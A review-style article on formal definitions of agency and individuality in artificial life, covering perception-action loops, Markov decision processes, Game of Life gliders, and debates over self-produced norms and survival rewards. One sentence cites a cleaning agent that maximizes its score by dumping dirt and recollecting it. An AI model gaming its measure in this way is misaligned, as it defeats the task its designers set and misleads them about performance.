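# Formal accounts of agency and individuality in artificial life

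## What standard agent models take as given

Artificial life is the study of life through computer simulations, robots and chemical preparations that people build. Christopher Langton, an American computer scientist, named the field in 1986 and organised its first conference at Los Alamos in 1987. He described its subject as "life as it could be". Researchers look for principles that would hold for any living thing, including kinds that never evolved on Earth, and test these principles by building systems that follow them.

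Artificial life research is usually sorted by material. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (Gershenson, Trianni and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes soft artificial life (simulation), hard (robots) and wet (chemistry and biochemistry). Soft work includes simulated flocks in which each bird follows three simple rules of motion. Robots are subject to real friction and sensor noise, which simulations tend to miss. Wet work includes self-propelled droplets and attempts to build protocells. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) keeps this division and links wet systems to the study of metabolism, self-maintenance and the passage from non-living to living matter. It also proposes a fourth material, groups of interacting language-model agents. According to *Microcosmos* (2026), which presents a simulator of filaments moving in fluid, many of the open problems that Bedau and colleagues listed in 2000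 remain unsolved.

An agent is a system that acts in an environment according to goals or norms, though researchers disagree about what else agency requires. Agents are central to artificial life because living organisms are the clearest examples of them. Most formal models of agents come from artificial intelligence and control engineering, where the designer already knows which object is the agent.

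### A thermostat, a robot and a bacterium

A room thermostat has a sensor, a switch and a set temperature. Someone in the house chose the temperature and a factory made the case, and if the boiler fails the thermostat stays on the wall unharmed. A robot that collects drink cans has many more sensors and movements, and it may drive to a charging point when its battery runs low. But a flat battery leaves its frame, motors and program as they were. A bacterium takes in nutrients and uses them to build and repair the membrane and the molecular machinery with which it takes in nutrients. If that activity stops for long enough, the bacterium falls apart. (The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of self-production autopoiesis.)

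Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give the usual definition of an agent in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence. An agent is anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and affecting them through actuators, the parts that carry out its actions. Its behavior is then a function from everything it has perceived so far to an action. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, lecture slides adapted from the book, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans, robots and software agents.

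Russell and Norvig acknowledge that this definition rules out very little. They write that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after receiving "2 + 2 =", though this would not help anyone understand calculators. They offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems and do not claim that it sorts the world into agents and non-agents. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, observe that the definition leaves out individuality, the property of being one distinguishable thing, for practical reasons. Individuality is the first of three conditions for agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009. An engineer designing an automated taxi can leave it out because they already know which object is the agent. A biologist who wants to know whether anything in a simulated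 chemical soup acts does not know in advance which parts of the soup to consider as possible agents.

### The perception-action loop

To write the definition mathematically, modellers start from a dynamical system, which is a set of possible states and a rule that determines how one state leads to the next. A trajectory is the system's full history from a given starting state. In a Markov chain, the rule gives a probability for each possible next state, and these probabilities depend only on the present state. For example, a battery's charge level forms a Markov chain if a half-charged battery has a 30% chance of running low in the next hour, whatever happened in the hours before. A state can also consist of many variables, each of which influences some of the others at the next step.

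The perception-action loop is a Markov chain with two variables at each step, one for the agent and one for the environment. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, writes the environment as E and the agent, or its memory, as M:

```
environment   E0 ----> E1 ----> E2 ----> ...
                 \  /     \  /
                  \/       \/
                  /\       /\
                 /  \     /  \
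agent         M0 ----> M1 ----> M2 ----> ...
```

Each arrow stands for an influence. The agent's next state depends on the present states of both the agent and the environment, and so does the environment's next state.

The diagram has no sensors or actions, but Biehl shows how to recover them from it. Two agent states count as the same action if they have the same effect on what the environment does next, whatever state the environment is in. In a thermostat, the reading may be 17.1 or 17.4 degrees, but the boiler responds only to whether the switch is closed, so all readings that close the switch count as one action. Grouping the environment's states by their effect on the agent gives the sensor values in the same way. Biehl then proves that adding these variables to the diagram leaves the probability of every joint history of agent and environment unchanged. The sensors and actions therefore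 follow from the dynamics and the split into M and E.

Nothing in the diagram determines the split between agent and environment. The drawing looks the same if the two rows are exchanged, and the modeller chooses which row to label "agent". *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) makes the same point for a more abstract model, in which an agent is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of actions and observations. Swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent.

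### Markov decision processes, reward and utility

Nothing in the loop so far is a goal. The most common way to add one is the Markov decision process, the basic model of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set it out in a chapter of their textbook, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step t the agent receives the state S<sub>t</sub> of the environment and selects an action A<sub>t</sub>. One step later it receives a number, the reward R<sub>t+1</sub>, and a new state S<sub>t+1</sub>. The whole environment reduces to one function,

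p(s′, r | s, a),

the probability that state s′ and reward r follow when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent's aim is to make its total future reward, the return, as large as possible on average. When the process has no natural end, modellers usually weight later rewards less by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G<sub>t</sub> = R<sub>t+1</sub> + γR<sub>t+2</sub> + γ²R<sub>t+3</sub> + …

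With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps after the next one counts for about 35% of its face value.

Sutton and Barto use a can-collecting robot as an example. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back to recharge. Searching on a low battery leaves the charge low with probability β and otherwise drains it completely. If the battery drains, somebody rescues the robot, the reward is −3, and the next state is "high". Suppose a search yields two cans on average, a wait yields one, and β is 0.9. The expected immediate reward for searching on a low battery is then 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the reward for waiting. In this calculation, a drained battery is equivalent to losing three cans.

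In many tasks the agent cannot see the full state. A partially observed Markov decision process adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent receives an observation instead of the state, so it must act on its history, or on a summary of that history that gives a probability for each possible state. If the robot's battery gauge is right 80% of the time and both charge levels were equally likely beforehand, a reading of "low" raises the probability of a low battery from 50% to 80%.

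Reward is easy to confuse with utility. In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome so that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The outcomes can be anything, including whole histories and events that the agent will never observe. For example, a person can prefer that a forest still stands a century after their death. Reward is a signal that arrives at each step, and the discounted sum of these signals is one restricted kind of utility function over histories. If the state records only the robot's present room, this sum cannot represent a preference for visiting each room exactly once unless the modeller adds a memory of visited rooms to the state.

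In either case, the standard comes from outside the agent. Russell and Norvig have the designer choose the performance measure, and warn that a cleaning agent scored on how much dirt it collects can maximize its score by dumping the dirt and collecting it again. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as part of the environment, even when it happens inside the robot's or animal's body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

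### What the modeller supplies

Before any of these models can run, somebody has to provide four things:

1. which variables are the agent, and by exclusion which are the environment;
2. the channels through which the agent senses and acts;
3. what the agent aims at;
4. that the agent goes on existing.

Sutton and Barto say that the boundary between agent and environment is a choice. Their general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, including a robot's motors or an animal's muscles and skeleton. But they also ask whether the driver of a car ends at the pedals, where the tyres meet the road, at the nerves that control the limbs, or at the decision where to go. Each answer gives a workable model. In practice, they write, choosing the states, actions and rewards settles the boundary. The boundary in software is also a choice. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*,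 Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) repeat Nan Jiang's example of a learning algorithm that processes its observations with a neural network. One can draw the line around the whole network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers.

Russell and Norvig tell the designer to specify the second and third items, the sensors and actuators and the performance measure, along with the environment, before designing anything. For the taxi, the sensors include cameras and a speedometer, the actuators include steering and brakes, and the performance measure trades safety and legality against profit. Biehl's construction shows that one could in principle compute the sensor and actuator channels once the boundary is in place, so the second item depends on the first. The performance measure doesn't depend on the boundary, since the same robot with the same sensors could collect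 cans or hide them.

The fourth item is easy to miss because it is only implicit in the model. The diagram of the loop has an M at every time step, and M always has some value. A modeller can name one of those values "dead", but the variable still exists. When the can-collecting robot drains its battery, the next row of the table has it working again at full charge. Many other tasks come in episodes, such as plays of a game, and each episode ends with a reset to a starting state.

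Reinforcement learning researchers have put more work into modeling environments than agents. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that environments have a standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, while agents have no comparable one. Particular learning algorithms are examples of what might drive an agent, but they don't provide a general model of what an agent is.

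### Cellular automata and the glider

A modeller can also supply none of the four. The world is then a set of variables that all follow the same law, and any agent has to arise within it. Biehl works in this setting because the laws of physics are the same with or without an organism, and a formal account of agents should therefore start from a world with that property.

Cellular automata are the simplest such worlds. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, and every cell repeatedly determines its next state from its own state and those of its neighbours. No central controller takes part. The best-known example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised and which became public in 1970. Its cells form a square grid, each cell is alive or dead, and each has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. All cells change together, by these rules:

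- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes alive.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

The rules are deterministic, so the Game of Life is a dynamical system, or equally a Markov chain in which every probability is 0 or 1. Most random starting grids settle into debris: still blocks, bars of three cells that flip back and forth, and now and then a glider. A glider consists of five live cells and passes through four phases. Here are the phases on a fixed patch of the grid, with the fifth frame showing the first phase again:

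```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At every step two cells die and two others come alive. The third phase is a mirror image of the first, and the fourth of the second. After four steps the original shape reappears one cell further down and one to the right, and on an empty grid the cycle repeats indefinitely.

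Cells are fixed places in the grid, so the glider moves only through changes in which cells are alive. Of the five cells alive at step 0, one is alive at step 4, and that one was dead at step 3. By step 8 none of the original five is part of the glider, so someone who had defined the agent at step 0 as "these five variables" would be tracking only dead cells.

### Patterns, entropy and mutual information

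To describe a glider in such a world, one needs a term for something that occupies certain cells at certain times. Biehl calls a set of variables together with the values they take a pattern, and calls it a spatiotemporal pattern when the variables belong to particular places and times. With two coins, for example, "first coin heads" is a pattern, and so is "first coin heads, second coin tails". "The coins match" is not a pattern, because it is true of both heads-heads and tails-tails, and no single assignment of values covers both. The probability of a pattern is the total probability of all the histories in which it occurs. In a deterministic world whose starting states are all equally likely, this is the number of histories that contain the pattern divided by the number of starting states.

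Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. For a variable X with values x,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten about 0.47, and a coin with two heads 0. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Two fair coins tossed separately have 1 bit each and 2 bits together, so their mutual information is 0. Now let someone toss the first coin and lay the second beside it with the same side up, but slip one time in ten. Each coin taken alone still shows heads half the time. The pair has an entropy of about 1.47 bits, and the mutual information is about 0.53.

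Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the mutual information that remains between X and Y, on average, once a third variable Z is known. It can be smaller or larger than I(X;Y). If a hidden toss Z decides how both coins land, the coins share 1 bit, but they share none given Z, because Z already accounts for the match. If the coins are instead tossed separately and Z records whether they match, they share no information on their own but 1 bit given Z, since anyone who knows Z and one coin can work out the other.

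All three quantities are averages over all the values the variables can take. The corresponding figure for a single pattern is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual probability to the probability it would have if its parts were independent. With the hand-laid coins, "both heads" has probability 0.45, compared with 0.25 for independent coins, which gives about 0.85 bits. "First heads, second tails" has probability 0.05, also compared with 0.25, which gives about −2.3 bits. This figure is negative because the parts of the pattern make each other less likely. Averaging over the four possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, gives the average of 0.53 bits again. Biehl and colleagues use the single-pattern figure to look for individuals because it can differ from one history of a world to another.

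## Thought experiments about where an agent begins and ends

The case against taking an agent's individuality for granted rests mainly on two papers that argue from imagined examples. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde ask in *Defining Agency* (2009) what separates a genuine agent from something people merely call an agent. Biehl and colleagues (2016) ask how anyone could find an agent in a complete physical description of the living world.

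### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and his co-authors start from definitions of agency that researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence had proposed since the 1990s. Most of these rely on words such as "goal", "action" and "perception", which need defining as much as "agent" does. What the definitions have in common is a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. The authors extract three conditions from this:

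- **Individuality:** the system is one distinguishable thing, and its own activity marks it off from its surroundings.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is a source of activity and is not merely coupled to its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** the activity can succeed or fail by some standard. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity, but a bacterium can fail to reach food.

They hold that each condition is necessary and that the three together are sufficient. Their ground for sufficiency is modest: they find it very difficult to conceive of a system that meets all three and is not an agent. They apply the conditions to five cases:

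| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Serves a norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | no |
| Person with a Parkinsonian tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten that its mother warms | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

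The kitten needs to stay warm, so the warming serves a norm of its body, but the mother does the moving. No row with a "no" for individuality has a "yes" in a later column, because individuality is a precondition of the rest in this account. Without an individual, nothing could be the source of an action or fail at it.

### The observer regress

Someone may call a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp a "workplace", but only their usefulness to that person makes these objects a system. The parts of a clock are physically connected, but a person still has to decide what belongs to the clock as a clock. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, people usually call a robot an agent only because its parts are connected and the whole does something a designer finds useful. They contrast this with organisms, following the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in 1968 that a living thing owns its identity,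 while an artifact has the identity people give it.

Suppose a system is an individual only because an observer distinguishes it from its surroundings. The observer is also an agent, and so must be an individual too. If that requires a second observer, the second requires a third, and the regress never ends. On this argument, an agent must define its own identity. It may still need help to come into being, as an animal may need parents and a community to develop. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats this argument to justify the individuality condition.

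Whether the regress is vicious depends on what the observer is supposed to contribute. A biologist can outline a cell in a photograph without anyone outlining the biologist, so there is no regress if the outline only describes the cell. The regress is vicious if the outline is supposed to make the cell an individual. It is then like a line of people who each have only the money that the next person lent them, which does not explain where the money came from, however long the line is.

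Even on that reading, the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. One observer who does not depend on another is enough to stop the regress. If human beings are individuals in their own right, they can confer identity on thermostats and robots. The regress therefore shows that not every individual can owe its identity to an observer, but showing that a robot with a conferred identity fails to be an agent takes a further premise. Barandiaran and his co-authors supply it with the normativity condition, which requires that the norm be the system's own. Whether a goal given from outside would also suffice is a separate dispute.

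One can also accept the observer's role and deny that it leads to a regress. Abel and colleagues reply to the 2009 conditions by arguing that each holds only relative to a reference frame, which is a set of commitments about where the boundary lies, which variables count as causes, and what counts as a goal or as adaptation. They illustrate the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person using a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may count as part of what the person acts and observes with, or as part of the surroundings. The regress does not refute this position, because a frame is not an agent and so needs no further observer, just as a car can have a speed relative to the road with nobody standing there. But Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary and leave open which principles for choosing one are defensible. *Formalising the intentional stance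 1* (2024) is more cautious. It studies what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, without deciding whether a "true" agent must meet further criteria.

If an agent's boundary depends on perspective, many things can count as agents. In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti define an agent as a system that models its environment and uses the model in later interactions. On this account, ants are agents and so, in the appropriate context, is the anthill. An atom can qualify when a theory treats it as a composition of particles, but not when a theory treats it as a single unit. Even one electron could qualify if it sorted its interactions by position and spin, which they admit is counterintuitive. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to look for a boundary that the system itself draws, whatever the merits of the regress.

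### The gliding bird, the diver and the tremor

An individual constantly exchanges matter and energy with its environment, and we need a way to tell which of these exchanges are its actions. One proposal is that the agent is whichever side supplies and manages the energy for an exchange. This correctly classifies a cell as acting when it pumps ions out through its membrane, but not when it bursts because water flows in.

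Treating whatever supplies most of the energy for a movement as its cause gives the wrong answer for a gliding bird. The wind does nearly all the work of carrying the bird, yet the bird reaches its destination by moving its wings slightly. One can say that these slight movements caused the bird to fly there, but that uses a different notion of cause, since they supply only a tiny share of the total energy.

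Another proposal is to use a statistical measure, such as mutual information, of how well changes in each side predict later changes in the other, and to call the more influential side the agent. Barandiaran and colleagues compare a person who dives from a cliff with a person who falls off it. Gravity and air resistance dominate both descents. The physical difference is confined to a split second at the edge, and a statistical measure would probably miss it without a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls. Such measures also tend to assume that a system's statistical behavior stays the same over time, which often isn't true. The gliding bird may also be a difficult case, because gusts of wind come before the wing movements that respond to them and could look like the leading influence.

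The Parkinsonian tremor is the reverse of the bird's case, in which the bird acts although most of the energy comes from elsewhere. The patient's muscles supply the energy for the tremor, and the movement begins inside the patient's body. Both tests therefore identify the patient as the source, but people do not regard a tremor as something the patient does. The tremor is not an action because there is no standard by which it could succeed or fail.

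In place of energy and influence, the authors propose modulation. An agent changes some of the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. They write S for the state of the agent, E for the state of the environment, and Q for all the conditions and constraints on the interaction:

dS/dt = F<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)

dE/dt = G<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)

Δp = H<sub>T</sub>(S), where p is part of Q

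The first two equations are symmetrical because the agent and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. The last equation is asymmetrical because the agent's state alone changes some of the conditions, p, during a limited interval T. For example, a diver standing on a cliff interacts with solid ground until a short sequence of muscle movements replaces that interaction with free fall under gravity. The same movements in the middle of a field would produce only a small jump, so their effect also depends on the conditions in Q that the diver does not control.

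The equations still depend on the modeller, because they take S and E as given and so don't determine the boundary between them. The modeller also partly chooses what counts as a condition and what counts as a state. If the angle of the bird's wing is treated as a condition of the airflow, the bird modulates the airflow by changing the angle. If the angle is treated as one more variable in S, it belongs in the first equation, and the model describes two systems influencing each other. The authors argue that some constraints can't readily be rewritten this way, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge. But they concede that the choice is often up to the modeller and that a principled account of the asymmetry is still missing.

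### A definition without an observer

The three conditions say what an agent must be like. The authors also want to describe an organisation that would produce all three by itself. On their definition, a system S is an agent for a particular coupling with an environment (that is, a particular way in which the two affect each other) if:

1. S is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and each would tend to run down if isolated from the network. The environment consists of the outside processes that can affect S and that S affects. S also depends on certain conditions that in turn depend on the environment.
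2. S changes the constraints on the coupling, and the change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

A process that would run down on its own in this way is precarious. Individuality comes from the processes' dependence on one another, so whatever belongs to the network is part of the individual, regardless of any observer. Because the network can fall apart, some changes are bad for its continuation, and this is the source of norms. *Transforming Agency* (2024), which uses the definition to compare living agents with large language models, puts the steps in order. The system first individuates itself, this process sets norms of viability (the conditions under which the system continues to exist), and the system then regulates its exchanges by those norms.

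Under this definition, a system is an agent only with respect to a particular coupling. A bacterium can be an agent in swimming towards sugar but not in the passive osmosis occurring at the same time. The definition does not require a membrane or even life, since the processes could be habits or patterns of activity in a brain.

The definition has trouble with things that an organism makes and relies on. A beaver's dam decays unless the beaver repairs it, and the beaver depends on the pond behind it. On a literal reading of the first clause, the upkeep of the dam is part of the beaver. Barandiaran et al. do not discuss beavers, but they leave open whether features of the environment that keep depending on the agent are part of it, and what status tools have. Bohr's stick raises the same question, which is a problem here because the account was meant to need no observer.

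They also set a test for an ideal definition. Someone applying it to a model whose variables and parameters carry no information about what they represent should be able, almost automatically, to separate system from environment, identify the norms, and determine whether the system is an agent. They say their own definition is not yet complete.

### Finding a bacterium in a model of the biosphere

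Biehl and colleagues imagine a dynamical system that approximates the whole biosphere, including the radiation that arrives from the sun and the radiation that leaves. The approximation is close enough that a run with suitable starting conditions should contain things that correspond to real organisms. Even if we are told exactly which variables make up one bacterium at a time t<sub>1</sub>, we still have to identify the variables that make it up later and those that make up organisms in other runs.

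**Metabolism.** Suppose the model's variables are the positions and motions of individual particles. The bacterium takes in some molecules and expels others, so we can't track it just by following the particles it contained at t<sub>1</sub>. At a later time t<sub>2</sub>, we would be following some particles that now drift in the surrounding water and missing others that have since become part of the cell.

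**Motility.** Suppose instead that the model describes fields, so that its variables are quantities such as chemical concentrations at each point in space. Replacing molecules is then no longer a problem in itself, because a region can keep a similar concentration while individual molecules come and go. We can track the bacterium by watching the region it occupied at t<sub>1</sub>, but only until it swims out of that region.

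A model that treats an agent as a fixed set of particles can follow it as it moves, but fails when metabolism replaces those particles. A model that treats the agent as a fixed region of space allows for the exchange of molecules but not for movement. Neither model works for a bacterium, which both metabolises and moves.

Metabolism and motility rule out a set of variables that is fixed over time, but a set that changes with time can accommodate both. For a glider in the Game of Life, one can list the cells it occupies at step 0, at step 1, and so on. Biehl observes in his thesis that sets of variables chosen separately for each time step can represent this kind of change.

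A fixed timetable of which variables make up an organism at each moment fails when the model runs again from a different starting state. If the continents were shifted slightly, the biosphere could presumably still contain living things, but the variables that made up a bacterium at t<sub>1</sub> in one run might describe seawater at t<sub>1</sub> in another, or might never belong to an organism at all. A single animal's behavior raises the same problem. An animal that eats an apple comes to consist partly of the apple's molecules, but if it had eaten a pear instead, it would have come to consist partly of the pear's, so no single timetable can be right for both histories.

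This challenge also rules out more sophisticated methods. In 2014, David Krakauer and colleagues proposed an algorithm that assigns each variable at each time step to either the individual or the environment. It can handle metabolism and motility, but because it relies on averages such as mutual information, it returns the same division for every possible history. Biehl and his co-authors conclude that no method with this limitation can represent agents in general.

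Their premise is less certain for the real biosphere than for an artificial one. Nobody can restart the Earth with its continents moved, and they acknowledge that they assume, but cannot prove, that other histories with living organisms exist. Biehl supports this assumption with the example of two identical aquariums that hold different fish. Both obey the same laws of physics, so each fish could have been where the other is. The assumption is easy to check in a cellular automaton. If the glider starts a few cells to the left, at every step it occupies different cells than in the original run.

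### Could new coordinates hold the agent still?

The 2016 paper concedes that a change of coordinates might make it possible to follow an organism by following a fixed set of variables. A change of coordinates describes the same system with new variables calculated from the old ones. The paper identifies no such change for organisms, but one is easy to find for a lone glider. If we number the cells from an origin that moves one cell down and one to the right every four steps, the glider stays within one small patch and only cycles through its phases.

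With more than one kind of object, relabelling can become impossible. According to Biehl, it fails when one individual stays on its cells, another moves, and both occupy the same cell at some step, even if they do so in different histories. For example, a still block might cover a certain cell throughout one history, while in another history a glider covers that cell at step 0 and has moved clear of the block's position by step 8. A successful relabelling would give each object the same labels at both steps. But the two objects' sets of cells overlap at step 0 and not at step 8, and relabelling cells cannot change whether two sets overlap, so no relabelling works for both objects.

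A more powerful change of coordinates could depend on the state of the world. For example, one could measure every position from the centre of the glider, wherever it is in a given history. This would work for any history with exactly one glider, but calculating the coordinates requires a rule for locating the glider, which is what the search was meant to find. Relatedly, Biehl and colleagues say that a criterion for refocusing on an agent should be connected to any transformation into the agent's own coordinates. The concession therefore leaves the logical possibility open but does not make the practical problem much easier.

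### When a fixed boundary is justified

According to Biehl, a fixed set of variables can still represent one individual if every combination of values they can take is a state of that individual. Using the perception-action loop means assuming this about its agent variable M. The assumption is reasonable for a robot controller with 16 bits of memory, since each of the 65,536 possible settings is a state of the same controller. It is unreasonable for a bacterium-sized region of pond water, because many of the region's possible states contain only water.

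Biehl expresses the difference by separating variation in value from variation in extent. An individual varies in value when it occupies the same variables in two histories but with different values, and in extent when it occupies different variables. In the loop, the agent can vary only in value.

A fixed boundary can also be a good approximation over short periods. During the few seconds in which a bacterium responds to a change in sugar concentration, a modeller can treat its receptors and flagella (the filaments it rotates to swim) as a fixed set of parts and may predict its swimming well. The same model cannot represent how the bacterium forms, divides or ceases to exist, because the variables that represent the agent are present at every time step.

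### From imagined cases to requirements

In his thesis, Biehl calls the reasoning behind the biosphere example the non-preclusion argument. If some agents are known to show a phenomenon, and a proposed definition of individuals makes that phenomenon impossible, the definition leaves out those agents and one should reject it. Not every individual has to show the phenomenon. A definition may still count a block in the Game of Life as an individual, even though the block never moves. The argument depends little on whether bacteria are agents, because humans also replace their molecules, move about and could have been elsewhere.

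Biehl calls these arguments heuristic and does not claim to derive his definition from them. Birth, death, growth and replication should each add a further requirement, but he leaves them for later work.

The requirements are about individuality, which is only part of agency. Barzegar and colleagues object that the 2009 and 2016 accounts are hardly fully naturalised, because both still refer to notions such as perception and action. This is only partly fair to Biehl and colleagues, who refuse to use any such notion unless the system's dynamics define it. But their paper postpones those definitions to a second stage, in which perception, action and goal-directedness would separate agents from rocks and other persistent objects.

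A definition can also satisfy the requirements and still be useless. Suppose every spatiotemporal pattern counts as an individual. Some of these patterns move, some exchange their parts, and different patterns occur in different histories, so the definition excludes none of the three phenomena. But it also counts half a glider and half of a distant block together as one individual. Biehl sets this option aside as trivial and compares it to the philosophical view that any collection of objects makes up a further object. He calls the remaining task of choosing among the patterns the problem of identity. The 2016 paper proposes a measure of how strongly the parts of a pattern belong together, but describes its first results as inconclusive about whether the measure tracks the structures that matter for agents.

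## Whether a reward can represent a system's own survival

Normativity, one of the 2009 conditions for agency, requires an agent to act by its own norms, but a designer supplies the reward in a Markov decision process. Critics in the tradition of autopoiesis object that an organism's standard of success comes from whatever keeps the organism in existence, and that nobody has to supply it.

### A standard that nobody sets

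Barandiaran and colleagues take the core of the argument from Jonas, who wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". Unlike a stone, which persists without doing anything, a cell has to keep acting to persist. Its reactions must run at suitable rates, and it can fail to recover from a disturbance. On this view, these are facts about how the cell is organised, and they would hold even if no biologist had ever seen a cell.

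Self-production alone gives a very coarse norm, because a cell either persists or it doesn't. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued that it cannot explain why some conditions are better or worse for an organism that survives both. He added adaptivity, a system's capacity to distinguish changes that move it towards the limits of its viability from changes that move it away, and to counteract the first kind before it reaches a limit. A bacterium is adaptive in this sense if it leaves a patch of water when the sugar is running low but has not run out. Barandiaran and Moreno add that adaptivity needs a regulatory subsystem partly decoupled from the metabolism it regulates.

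Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, turned this into a criticism of robotics. Many roboticists had hoped that a body with sensors and motors would make the world meaningful to a machine. Froese and Ziemke argue that such a body is necessary but not sufficient, because the meaning may still exist only from the designer's perspective. They say an artificial agent also needs adaptivity and constitutive autonomy, which means that the system's own activity makes it the system it is. Their criticism is about robots as models of natural agents, and they accept that an engineer who only wants a robust robot may need neither property.

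Barandiaran and colleagues allow that some norms, such as social ones, come partly from outside the individual, so a standard's outside origin can't be the whole problem. The individual adopts such a norm and acts on it, and success or failure then has some effect on the individual. A designer's reward need not have any such effect, and the can-collecting robot's penalty for a drained battery has none.

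Other philosophers doubt that self-maintenance produces norms. *Living systems*, a critique of theories that put autopoiesis at the centre of cognition, disputes that the dynamics of organism and environment justify talk of purposes. A candle flame goes out unless it melts more wax, but few people would say that it ought to melt wax. Defenders can reply that a flame, unlike an adaptive system, does nothing different when the wax is about to run out. But this reply only separates self-maintaining systems that regulate themselves from those that don't, without showing that regulation produces norms. Someone who thinks "the cell will fall apart unless it finds sugar" is a plain prediction will say the same about "the cell will fall apart unless it regulates its search for sugar".

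### One point for every step alive

A modeller can respond to the objection by making survival the reward. Suppose a cell earns a reward of 1 for each time step in which it is alive and 0 once it is dead, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it stays where it is, it has a 0.2 chance of dying at each step. If it forages, the chance is 0.05. Let s be the probability of surviving a step. The value V of following one of these policies forever is the reward for the present step plus the discounted value of being in the same position at the next step, if the cell gets that far:

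V = 1 + 0.9 × s × V, so V = 1 / (1 − 0.9s).

Staying put is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 3.57 and foraging is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 6.90, so the optimal policy is to forage. In a choice like this one, a designer's reward and the cell's own need to survive lead to the same action, and an observer who saw only the behavior could not tell which was responsible.

The discount factor is less innocent than it looks. It has the same effect on the calculation as an extra 10% risk of death at every step, a risk that the cell doesn't run. Suppose there is also a sheltered crevice nearby. Crossing to it takes one step and kills the cell with probability 0.3, but inside it the risk is only 0.01 a step. The values then depend on the discount factor as follows:

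| Policy | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | No discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 3.57 | 4.17 | 5 |
| Forage | 6.90 | 10.26 | 20 |
| Cross to the crevice | 6.78 | 12.18 | 71 |

Without a discount, each value is the expected number of steps the cell will live. Entering the crevice is by far the best choice without a discount, but staying out is better at γ = 0.9, and nothing about the cell determines which column is correct.

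### Division, fusion and a new membrane

So far the model has needed only two labels, "alive" and "dead". Now let the cell divide. Division takes one step, each daughter survives that step with probability 0.95, and afterwards the daughters can only forage. The value of dividing depends on what the modeller takes to have happened to the original cell:

- If division ends the original cell, dividing is worth 1, the reward for the present step. The cell should never divide.
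- If the original cell continues as one particular daughter, dividing is worth 6.90, exactly as much as foraging.
- If both daughters count, dividing is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 2 × 6.90, or about 12.8, and the cell should divide at once.

If the daughters can also divide and all descendants count, the total has no upper limit, because each round of division multiplies the expected discounted reward by 1.71. The chemistry is the same in every case, and only the rule that assigns the labels changes.

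Fusion raises the same question in reverse. When two cells merge into one, a modeller could record no deaths, one death or two. Replacing the membrane is a problem for any modeller who defined "alive" by pointing to a particular piece of membrane. Metabolism gradually replaces the membrane's molecules, so the model eventually records a death in a cell that is feeding normally. (The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes a related complaint, that utility theory lacks a concept of boundaries.)

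The reward model can represent survival once someone has defined survival, but for the cases above, that definition is most of the question. A defender of the model can fairly reply that biologists also disagree about whether a dividing bacterium survives, and that there may be no fact to find, but this doesn't make the reward the cell's own. Critics who say that an organism's organisation determines its norms must also show that it determines what happens to those norms when one cell becomes two.

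### Rewards that fit any behavior

Another defence of reward models is that some reward will fit almost anything a system does. For any rule that assigns an action to each possible history of observations, we can define the state of the decision process as the whole history and give a reward of 1 whenever the system follows the rule and 0 otherwise. Following the rule is then the optimal policy. An even simpler reward is 0 in every state, which makes all behavior optimal.

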